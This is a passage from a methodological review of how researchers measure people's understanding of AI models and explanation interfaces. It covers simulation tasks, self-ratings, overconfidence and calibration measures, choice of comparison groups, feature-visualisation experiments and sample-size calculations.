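Asking people to explain how a chatbot produces a reply, or to draw the steps between pressing "send" and the first word appearing, may reveal beliefs that no multiple-choice question would have included. Someone might draw the chatbot looking up the reply in a database, for example. But these answers are hard to mark. Researchers have to decide in advance what earns credit and check that two markers agree, and even then the scores partly reflect how well people write or draw. People also leave out things they know, so an omission may not indicate a gap in understanding.

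Asking people to explain their thinking can change the behaviour under study. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), 11 people thought aloud while an AI helped them judge whether meals were high in fat. Eight preferred explanations that showed four similar meals over ones that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. When other people did the same task online without thinking aloud, 63% preferred the lists. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that thinking aloud made people pay more attention to the explanations than they normally would. That is plausible, but the groups also differed in other ways. Those who thought aloud were mainly graduate students, and the online participants were paid crowdworkers.

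### Self-ratings

The easiest way to measure understanding is to ask people whether they understand. Hase and Bansal had participants answer "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a scale from 1 to 7. They checked whether people who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict the model's output correctly with its help. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The range for the income data was almost the same.

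The study found no evidence that ratings track understanding, but it was too small to rule out a modest link. Comparisons between the methods were also mixed. On the income data, LIME had the highest average rating (5.4) and the largest improvement in accuracy. A combination of several explanations at once had the second-highest rating (5.1) but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. Self-ratings are a reasonable way to find out whether people will want to use an interface, but a poor substitute for testing their understanding.

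### When the measures disagree

The largest of these studies shows that even a good simulation score can be misleading. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first two, most participants saw one of four versions of the apartment model. Each version used either two or eight facts about the apartment, and either showed or hid the model's workings. The versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment, so differences between the groups came from the presentation.

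People who saw the workings of the two-fact model predicted its output better than the other three groups did, by roughly 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations based on the test statistics. The version that displayed all eight facts and their weights was the hardest to predict. But on ordinary apartments, people with the clear two-fact model followed its advice no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box, even though following it would have improved their estimates.

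The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added its usual $350,000 per bathroom, which made its price far too high. People who could see the workings of either version of the model corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The gap was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, which used typical US prices. On a similar but less extreme apartment, the two groups stayed about equally close to the model's price.

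Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload, where people busy with the model's numbers fail to notice that the apartment is unusual. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the gap disappeared. That fits the overload explanation, but the order of the questions could also explain it. In the first two experiments, people had just guessed the model's price, and those who could see its workings guessed closer to the inflated figure, which may have influenced their own estimates.

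The fourth experiment therefore dropped the guessing step. The gap came back, at about 0.35 standard deviations on each of two odd apartments, so the earlier guess can't have been the whole cause. Some participants also saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. For them, the gap was zero for one apartment and about 0.16, no longer statistically significant, for the other. This reasonably supports the overload explanation, though the message also told people to take the oddity into account, so it may have worked partly as an instruction.

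The fat-content experiments found a different mismatch. Buçinca and colleagues asked 183 people to predict the AI's decisions and 102 others to make the decisions themselves, most of them with the AI's help. The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right 75% of the time. People predicted its decisions equally well with either kind of explanation (64% correct), and they trusted and preferred the one with similar meals. Most people who made the decisions themselves trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw the lists answered correctly 48% of the time, compared with 63% for people who saw similar meals.

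A designer who relied on the prediction task, or on people's preferences in the real task, would not have chosen the explanation that helped most with errors. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skip it. The prediction task also had the second shortcut described above. Participants could see each meal's true fat content, so anyone who assumed the AI was always right would have scored about 75%, well above the actual average. The 64% is therefore hard to interpret as evidence of understanding.

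Faithfulness scores don't predict simulation scores either. Colin and colleagues trained people to anticipate a classifier's predictions using one of six kinds of saliency map, then tested them on new pictures without the maps. They divided each group's accuracy by that of a group trained without maps. On pictures of wolves and huskies, where the classifier relied on the background, the best method (GradCAM) scored 1.34, so people predicted the classifier about a third more accurately. A map that highlighted whatever stood out in a picture, computed without the classifier, scored 0.95, which ruled out that any map would help by making people look harder. The best score was 1.13 on two leaf families, and no method helped on two species of fox.

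The methods that did best on a standard faithfulness test were among the least useful to people on the wolf and leaf tasks. Colin and colleagues suggest that saliency maps fail on the fox task because they show which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. Learning that the ears mattered is little help when both species have similar ears.

### How a near-perfect score can mean little

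Several of these problems appear together in the evaluation of ELIA. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) introduces a web application that presents three analyses of a language model: a heatmap of influential words, a map of the kinds of task a prompt resembles, and a diagram of features passing information between layers. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes a plain-language explanation of each chart.

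Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science undergraduates, with three multiple-choice questions for each of its three pages. Novices averaged 0.95, people with intermediate experience 0.98 and experts 1.00. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not statistically significant (p = 0.23). They took this as a sign that ELIA had reduced barriers to comprehension across experience levels.

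The scores are not evidence that the gap between novices and experts is small. Novices got, on average, less than half a question wrong out of nine, so the test had almost no room to show a difference between the groups, even if their understanding differed. The difference it did show favoured the experts. With only 18 people, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.7, which includes both no relationship and a strong one.

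We also can't tell how much ELIA helped, because no group answered the questions without it. Computer science students may have already known many of the answers. Eidt and Feldhus report that participants often relied on the facilitator in the room for context, which may have helped them answer. The study is more informative about what participants liked. They rated the task map and the feature diagram well above the heatmap, which many found confusing.

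ELIA's automatic accuracy check splits each written explanation into separate claims and compares them with the data behind the chart. It confirmed between 87% and 100% of the claims, depending on the type of explanation, but it doesn't test whether the chart itself matches the model. For more general claims, the model that wrote the explanation also judges it, under fixed rules. In one case it approved a statement about what early layers do partly because the statement agreed with "a well-established general principle", a reason that would apply whatever the chart showed.

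Eidt and Feldhus separately tested the feature diagram against the model. Removing the features and connections identified in the diagram changed the model's output much more than removing random ones. That test could also have supplied better questions for the students. They could have looked at the diagram for a new prompt and predicted which of two features would change the model's answer more when removed. The correct choice would be the feature drawn larger in half the questions and the one drawn smaller in the other half. Few novices would have scored 95% on these questions without understanding something about the model.

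## Comparing people's confidence with their accuracy

Suppose two people each answer six out of ten questions about a chatbot correctly. One has a fair idea which four answers are wrong, and the other is sure of all ten. Only the first person knows when to double-check. An interface that makes people slightly more accurate but far more certain could therefore leave them worse off. Researchers can detect this only if they record people's confidence alongside their answers.

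### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they know how a zip works until they try to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a study of how people overestimate their own understanding. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step account of the mechanism, answered a question that required understanding it, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

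*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed for why people overestimate their understanding. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. If they can name a system's main parts, they feel that they know how the parts work. They also find it harder to tell whether an explanation of a mechanism is complete than whether they know a fact such as the name of a capital city. And most people get little practice at explaining mechanisms. Interfaces that consist largely of labels, such as a Neuronpedia page or a sunburst chart, have an obvious risk of making people feel that they understand a system because they know the names of its parts.

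Later authors add other causes. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to connect a phone to it, not to learn about radio waves. In the terms used earlier, they mistake a functional mental model for a structural one. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people also treat information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge.

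*Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining one phenomenon can also expose the illusion of understanding for an unrelated one. A fall in ratings therefore doesn't prove that someone has found a particular gap in their knowledge, because the exercise may make people more modest in general.

### Rating, testing and rating again

Chromik and colleagues adapted the procedure to test explanations of an AI model. Participants played private lenders on a loan website. They saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with the model's estimate of the borrower's risk of missing a payment. The model combined 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each borrower. The display coloured facts red if they raised the estimate and blue if they lowered it, with stronger colours for larger effects.

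The colours came from Shapley values, a popular form of feature attribution. The method takes the difference between the model's estimate for a borrower and an average risk, here 32%, and divides it among the facts about that borrower. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points.

The study included 40 people from a university mailing list, each supervised by a moderator over video, and 107 crowdworkers, who worked on their own. Everyone explored the explanations, wrote 50 to 100 words about how the model behaved, predicted its output in eight questions and then saw their results. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each step. The crowdworkers also rated it at the start, after studying the model's predictions without explanations.

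| Mean rating of own understanding | Moderated (40) | Crowdworkers (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations seemed to help at first, raising the crowdworkers' average rating by 0.42. Their average then fell by 1.11, ending lower than before they had seen any explanation. The moderated group's average fell by 0.87. Overall, 72% of the crowdworkers and 63% of the moderated participants lowered their rating by at least one point.

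The participants' test scores suggest that they had learned a little. On average, the crowdworkers got 2.66 of the eight questions right and the moderated group got 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. These averages are about 13% and 16% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The crowdworkers were more confident than the moderated group during the test, although their predictions were further from the model's.

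Most of the crowdworkers' drop came when they saw their results. People can lower their rating without much reflection once they learn that they got two or three questions out of eight right. The moderated group's drop of 0.65 after writing is closer to what Rozenblit and Keil observed, because these participants had not yet been told their results. Chromik and colleagues think that the moderator's presence made this group work harder, and its members did spend longer writing than the crowdworkers (10.9 minutes against 6.7), but the two groups also came from different populations.

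The drop also doesn't show how overconfident people were at first. Chromik and colleagues defined a 4 on the scale as understanding the relative importance of the facts, and a 7 as also understanding the exact effects of their values and how they interact. Most of the test questions asked for the model's estimate to within a 20-point band, so someone who deserved a 4 could still do badly. Everyone took the steps in the same order and there was no comparison group, so some of the initial rise may have come from spending longer with the loans.

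In *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Elsayed and Verheyen (2024) asked 170 students who didn't study computer science to rate their understanding of how ChatGPT works. The average was 4.17 out of 7. After 80 of them tried to explain step by step how it produces its responses, their ratings fell. The other 90, the comparison group, read a university's warning against submitting AI-written work. Their ratings rose, even though the warning didn't explain how ChatGPT works.

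Answering the same question twice therefore doesn't fully explain the decline in the first group. The rise in the second group is a reason for caution about using self-ratings to measure understanding, since reading almost anything about a system may increase them. Elsayed and Verheyen note that some students may have felt expected to report an improvement. They also found that about 36% of the written explanations described what ChatGPT does or how to use it, not how it works, which fits the idea that people mistake one kind of knowledge for the other. Neither task changed how likely students said they were to submit ChatGPT's text as their own.

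### Three measures of the gap

To compare confidence with accuracy directly, researchers need participants to give a probability that each answer is right. A rating of understanding can't be subtracted from a test score, because a 5 out of 7 has no known equivalent as a percentage. Let $c_j$ be a person's confidence in answer $j$, from 0 to 1, and let $y_j$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

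The simplest measure is mean confidence minus mean accuracy, $\bar{c} - \bar{y}$. A positive result means the person is overconfident on average. But a result of zero can hide large errors, because overconfidence on some questions cancels out underconfidence on others.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(c_j - y_j)^2$$

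The Brier score is an average of squared errors, so lower is better. A wrong answer at 90% confidence counts as 0.81 and a right one as only 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the score most. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Getting more answers right usually improves the score, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean that people judge their own knowledge better.

The within-person slope of correctness on confidence captures whether people are more often right when they feel surer:

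$$b = \frac{\sum_j (c_j - \bar{c})(y_j - \bar{y})}{\sum_j (c_j - \bar{c})^2}$$

A slope of 1 means that answers given with 10 points more confidence are right 10 points more often, and a slope of 0 means that they are right no more often. Researchers calculate the slope for each person, or fit a statistical model that accounts for differences between people, because pooling everyone's answers can be misleading. If more knowledgeable people are also more confident, the pooled slope will be positive even if no individual can tell their good answers from their bad ones. The slope is undefined for someone who gives the same confidence every time, and unreliable for someone who answers only a few questions.

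In an invented example, a participant answers 200 yes-or-no questions about a model, half at 55% confidence and half at 75%, and gets 60% right. With a display, accuracy rises to 61%, but the two confidence levels rise to 68% and 88%, so mean confidence rises from 65% to 78%. Depending on which answers are right, the more confident ones may still be more accurate, or confidence may no longer be related to accuracy.

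| Invented example | No display | Display, link kept | Display, link lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the less confident half | 50 of 100 | 51 of 100 | 61 of 100 |
| Right answers in the more confident half | 70 of 100 | 71 of 100 | 61 of 100 |
| Mean confidence minus mean accuracy | 5 points | 17 points | 17 points |
| Brier score | 0.233 | 0.257 | 0.277 |
| Slope | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Accuracy alone would suggest that the display made almost no difference, while confidence alone might make it look like a success. The first measure shows that overconfidence more than tripled, but it doesn't distinguish the two versions. The Brier score gets worse in both, and with the display the participant would have scored better by giving 50% confidence for every answer. If the participant were still less confident in the answers more likely to be wrong, the slope alone would not reveal the overconfidence.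 A warning to be less sure might correct it in that case, but wouldn't help someone whose confidence had stopped tracking accuracy at all.

### Explanations that raise confidence more than accuracy

People can be overconfident about how well they understand a model, about whether one of its answers is right, or about the subject it is discussing. Studies of all three are often cited together as evidence that explanations cause overconfidence, but only the first kind tests whether someone understands the model.

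*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how well people judge a model's answers. The 301 participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o to exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Most answers came with an explanation written by the same model. Few participants could rely on their own knowledge. When people who had seen GPT-3.5's responses answered the exam questions themselves, they got 51% right, almost the same as the model's 52%.

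Steyvers and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. (In the invented example, the participant without a display would score 0.60, counting ties as half.) People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so those probabilities contained useful information about the answers' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

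The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind stated only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the third kind. Participants were also overconfident about the exam answers overall but, unlike the comparison of lengths, that result may partly reflect the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so someone with a sensible idea of a model's usual accuracy would have overestimated it here.

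In the preprint *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions and then tried to explain them. One group first got explanations by asking a customised ChatGPT, which gave answers the researchers had prepared. Another group read the same texts directly, and a third read nothing. The ChatGPT group's ratings fell the most between the prediction and the attempt, and its explanations were less accurate than those of the students who had read the texts directly. Both groups received the same text, so the difference between them must have come from how they obtained it. These results concern students' overconfidence about the topics rather than about ChatGPT.

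*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 27 people solved each of a set of visual puzzles three times: alone, after seeing an AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of that answer. The AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while confidence barely changed, going from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. After the explanation, confidence rose to 3.81 but accuracy was slightly lower, at 48.8%. The 0.20 rise in confidence is small, however, and nobody made a third attempt without an explanation, so having another look at the puzzle might also have made people more confident.

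Explanations may not need any content to gain people's trust. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and Krémer, 2019) compared real explanations, empty ones and none at all in a prototype that recommended food. Participants trusted the prototype about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. However, the study measured trust in the system, which is not the same as confidence in an answer that researchers can mark. With 30 participants in three groups, it could also easily have missed a real difference.

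A much larger set of experiments, on scientific explanations, suggests how words can satisfy people without informing them. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), Cruz and Lombrozo gave people circular explanations, such as that candy gives off light when crushed because crushing it can produce light. Adding a phrase about colliding "charged leptons" made such explanations more satisfying, by 0.68 points on an average of 2.81. Invented terms such as "dryholysis" had a similar effect. Jargon didn't make complete explanations any more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that people notice that a circular explanation is missing something but assume that the jargon supplies it. The effect was smaller when people were asked a follow-up question or had to write their own explanation. These experiments didn't involve AI, but a display that reports only that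 a feature "activated" could have much the same effect.

Poor explanations can also lower people's opinion of a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. This doesn't necessarily contradict the food study, because a vague sentence gives people less to object to than an explanation that looks wrong.

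Experts also seem to trust the charts in interpretability tools too readily. Chromik and colleagues report that in a study by Kaur and colleagues (2020), data scientists and machine learning engineers took the charts at face value and failed to use them to find problems in the data or the model. Chromik and colleagues don't give a figure for how far the experts' confidence exceeded their accuracy.

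### Why other experiments found no added confidence

The main counterexample is *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020). In this study, 300 people judged either whether someone had a high income or whether a defendant had reoffended. A third worked alone, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and a rule explaining it. Each person made 50 judgements and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5.

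People who saw only the AI's prediction were slightly more confident than people who worked alone. Adding the explanation did not significantly change confidence or accuracy. Within individuals, confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.48, so people tended to be right more often when they felt surer. Alufaisan and colleagues take this as a sign that people were fairly well calibrated, but the correlation, like the slope in the invented example, would be the same if everyone's confidence were much too high.

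Participants in this experiment learned after every judgement whether they had been right, which may have kept them from becoming overconfident. If an explanation had made them too sure, they would soon have seen their mistakes. The crowdworkers in the loan study got no such feedback until the end, when their ratings fell.

Several studies from 2026 also found no increase, all for people's confidence in their own decisions about the subject matter:

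- In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants decided whether to grant parole. Average confidence with an AI was 16.36 without explanations and 16.46 with them, a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations.
- In *Show me the evidence* (2026), about 200 people checked factual claims with an AI's help. The kind of explanation had no detectable effect on confidence (p = 0.65). When the AI was right, average confidence was between 5.80 and 5.86 out of 7 in every condition.
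- In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants liked the explanations and spent time looking at them, but their confidence in their decisions didn't change significantly.

Results look different when researchers ask about the model. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts explaining various models, with and without a description written by a language model. The descriptions raised people's ratings of how well they understood the model by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and the increase was largest among people who had seen the fewest such charts before. The researchers did not test what participants had learned, so the higher ratings could reflect real understanding, an illusion of it, or some of each.

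This contrast suggests that the effect depends partly on what people are rating. Explanations tend to make people feel they understand a model better, but usually don't make them surer of a specific decision of their own. A likely reason is that understanding has no clear end point, as Rozenblit and Keil described. Someone rating their understanding of a model has no obvious standard to measure it against, whereas someone deciding on parole has a particular case to be unsure about. The small puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues is an exception. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues also judged specific answers, but they knew little about the topics, so they had little to go on except how the explanation sounded.

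Confidence can also rise for good reason. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 other people questions from a law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%. The group with explanations was the most accurate and also gave the highest ratings of understanding. A verbal argument lets readers check each step, which a heatmap of a visual puzzle doesn't. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when the wording reflected the model's confidence, though the analysis kept only responses where the wording and confidence matched. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites similar evidence that explanations can help people monitor themselves if the explanations make clear how the model's reasoning differs from theirs.

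Few experiments measure both how confident people are in their beliefs about a model and how accurate those beliefs are. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) measured both as ninety people predicted whether a model would answer questions about pictures correctly. Explanations made their predictions more accurate, though the gain was statistically significant only when the model was wrong. Explanations also raised the same people's confidence in the predictions that turned out to be right.

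The exception was a group who could redraw the model's attention map and see its answer change. They were more confident than the other groups that saw explanations, but less accurate. With 15 people per group, this difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason to test steering tools such as TalkTuner separately from displays that people only read. In cases the model got wrong, people predicted less accurately when they had rated an explanation as more helpful.

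Overconfidence is therefore most likely when people rate their overall understanding of a system, can't check what they have read and get no feedback. People looking at a chart of a chatbot's traits are usually in this position, so researchers have good reason to look for overconfidence in the chatbot trials. Self-ratings from PatchLens users need the same caution. Researchers can reduce the risk of being misled by asking people how likely each of their test answers is to be correct, as a probability, and withholding the results until the test is over, since earlier feedback could correct the overconfidence they want to measure.

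## Choosing the comparison group and the sample size

The ELIA study had no comparison group, so its high scores couldn't show that the tool had helped. To find out whether an interface helps, researchers need to randomly assign people to either the interface or a comparison condition, then give everyone the same questions. The choice of comparison condition determines what researchers can conclude from a difference in scores.

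### What each comparison isolates

Suppose that people who see the sunburst chart predict a chatbot's behaviour better than a comparison group does. The possible explanations depend on what the comparison group saw:

| Comparison group sees | What could explain the chart's advantage |
|---|---|
| No display | Anything about the chart, including the list of traits and the extra attention it attracts |
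| Trait names without values | The values, or just having a picture to study |
| The same chart with values from someone else's conversation | The true values, or harm done by the false ones |
| A simpler display of the same scores | The chart's design |
| A rival tool | Any difference between the two tools |

Comparing the chart with no display shows whether it is worth adding to a chat window, but not why it works. Reading names such as "toxic" and "sycophantic" alerts people to what to look out for, so they might do just as well without the rest of the chart. Including a group that sees only the names can test this.

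Shuffled or random values keep the chart's appearance but remove its information. Colin and colleagues used a saliency map computed without the classifier for this purpose, and the food recommender study used empty explanations. If people believe the false values, they will predict worse than people with no chart, and the real chart will look good by comparison even if nobody learned anything from it. Researchers who use shuffled values therefore also need a group that sees no chart, and they should tell participants about the deception afterwards.

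Comparing an elaborate display with a simpler one shows whether the added complexity is justified. Karny and colleagues gave one group a static chart, another a chart that updated during the conversation, and a third no chart, so they could separate the value of updating from the value of having a chart.

A rival tool is a fair comparison for someone choosing between two products, but a tie is hard to interpret. Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a browser tool that shows the architecture of a small language model, and the difference in test scores was inconclusive. Even a precise estimate of no difference would not have shown whether both tools had taught people a lot or neither had taught them anything.

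### Why a before-and-after test is not enough

A simpler design tests one group of people, lets them use the tool, and tests them again. Any improvement could come partly from practice, as in Hase and Bansal's study. Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to the tool. Lincroft and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which people used an interactive web page about one of four topics, read a static copy of it, or got no tutorial. For the language model topic, scores fell in every group, including the one with no tutorial. If the researchers had tested only the interactive page, they might have concluded that it confused people.

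A pre-test is still useful alongside a comparison group. It shows whether the groups started with similar knowledge, and researchers can make their estimate more precise by adjusting for what each person already knew. But it takes time and requires two sets of equally difficult questions. People also learn from the questions what to look for. Someone who has just failed a question about flattery will look for flattery in the chart, whereas an ordinary user might never glance at that wedge. With large groups, random assignment makes big differences at the start unlikely, so researchers can often do without a pre-test.

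Some researchers prefer a baseline session, in which people use a plain chat window before they get the display. Each person then acts as their own comparison, but practice again gives the second session an advantage. To correct for that, another group has to do both sessions without the display.

### How ordinary photographs changed the verdict on feature visualisation

Research on single neurons in image classifiers shows how much the comparison matters. Feature visualisation, a popular way to show what a neuron responds to, starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the neuron's activation as high as possible. The resulting synthetic image may contain eyes, feathers or stripes. It is supposed to isolate the cause of the activation, whereas a photograph of a bird contains feathers, a beak and some sky, any of which might be what the neuron detects.

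In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used a forced-choice task. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. A unit here is a set of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the picture. Between the two sets were two new photographs, and participants chose the one they thought would activate the unit more. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The researchers found the correct answer by running both photographs through the model, and participants didn't need to know what a neuron is.

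Ten people took part in the first experiment, and each did the task in all three conditions. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, close to 50% with no example images, and 92% with ordinary photographs that happened to activate the unit strongly or weakly. With photographs, they were also more confident in their correct answers and gave them about 3.7 seconds faster than with synthetic images. The synthetic images conveyed something about the unit, but less than the photographs, which are a much simpler display. Without the photograph condition, feature visualisation would have looked like a great success.

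A second experiment with 23 people produced the same ranking, with 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage because the test items are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to understand how a model treats real pictures, which seems right for most uses of these tools.

Synthetic images might still have been better at showing what causes a unit to activate. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore asked people to predict the effect of an intervention. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy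 that still activated the unit more strongly.

The researchers recruited five groups of 50 people online. One group saw synthetic images as examples, one saw photographs, one saw a mixture, and one saw photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. These four groups scored between 66% and 68%. The fifth group saw no examples and scored 60%.

That last figure shows why a no-display group is better than an assumed guessing rate. People can do fairly well without a display by assuming that a patch over the main object matters more than one over the sky. Always choosing the copy in which the patch hid less of the main object would have scored about 63%. Compared with a guessing rate of 50%, the synthetic images would seem to add 17 or 18 points, but they added only 7 or 8 over the no-display group. Even that gain may be slightly too high, because people without examples had less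 to look at and finished in about half the time, so they may have taken less care.

One of the four kinds of example could still be slightly better than another, because each group's average was uncertain by 3 to 5 points. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores, since two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the forced-choice task on nine image models with more than 1,900 participants. Participants scored around 80% with photographs, and none of the newer models was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the old classifier used in the earlier experiments. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every model tested with both.

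They then made the task harder for two of the models. The earlier test photographs had been among the most and least activating in the whole collection. When the researchers used photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead, scores fell sharply with photographs as examples and almost to 50% with synthetic images. An 80% score therefore reflects how well people recognise extreme cases, and is little evidence of whether they understand what a unit does the rest of the time. The same caution applies to any interface that illustrates a feature with its strongest examples.

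### Human tests of feature descriptions

For language models, the closest equivalent to the photographs is the text snippets that a feature's label is based on. A good test would give one group the label and another the snippets. Recent studies have mostly tested only one of the two.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed people five short texts at a time, without a label for the feature being tested. Four of the texts activated the feature, and people had to pick the one that didn't. Across 56 features from a small language model, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 78% when the four texts came from the top tenth of the feature's activations. This suggests people can often grasp a feature without a label. But the participants were the researchers themselves, who knew the subject well and had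 designed the task, so we can't infer from their scores how non-specialists would do.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, used only labels. For each of 50 features, three people read a label and chose which of two similar texts activated the feature. With Neuronpedia's default labels, they averaged 31 correct answers, where guessing would give 25. The average was higher with labels that Neuronpedia obtained from stronger models (37.3 for GPT and 40.7 for Claude), and highest, at 43.7, with labels from a model that He and colleagues trained for the purpose. The differences between labels are large enough to take seriously, but if the three people mostly agreed with each other, the score for the default labels is only about 1.7 standard errors above guessing.

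These two sets of scores aren't comparable because the features, the tasks and the difficulty of the wrong options differed. Neither study can show whether a label helps people more than the snippets it is based on. Feature visualisation did poorly in that kind of comparison.

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) compares prose labels with structured-notation labels for features of GPT-2. The participants were practitioners. Each saw the two formats on different features, so that reading one label for a feature couldn't reveal the meaning of the other. However, one format may be paired with easier features unless researchers swap the pairings for half the participants.

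In a more common test, according to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), researchers usually show raters the inputs that most activate a neuron and ask whether a description fits them. This doesn't measure people's understanding, and descriptions that are too broad score well. If a neuron responds only to dogs, "animal" fits all its top pictures, and raters never see the cats and horses that leave it inactive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead had raters say whether a concept was present in pictures chosen from the whole range of activations, then calculated how closely the answers tracked the neuron's response. Rating every picture in their collection would have cost about $600 per description. By choosing the most informative pictures and combining ratings more efficiently, they cut the cost of the whole study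 from $108,000 to $720.

The time participants need is a recurring problem. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants took an average of 25 minutes to work out what two features of an image model responded to and mark where each would be active in ten pictures. Such demands help explain why researchers use AI models instead. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) has GPT-5.6-Terra do the forced-choice task for 1,000 image features with several kinds of display, including one that adds pictures with the feature turned up and down. This is a sensible way to decide which displays to test on people.

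### How many people a study needs

The number of participants a study needs depends mainly on the size of the effect researchers want to detect. The usual measure of effect size is Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores within a group. If people with a display average 66%, people without it average 60%, and the standard deviation is 20 points, $d$ is 6/20, or 0.3.

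Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each is

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. Because $d$ is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people:

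| Effect ($d$) | People per group | Total for two groups | Total for five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | 50 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 | 320 |
| 0.36 | about 120 | about 240 | about 600 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 800 | 2,000 |

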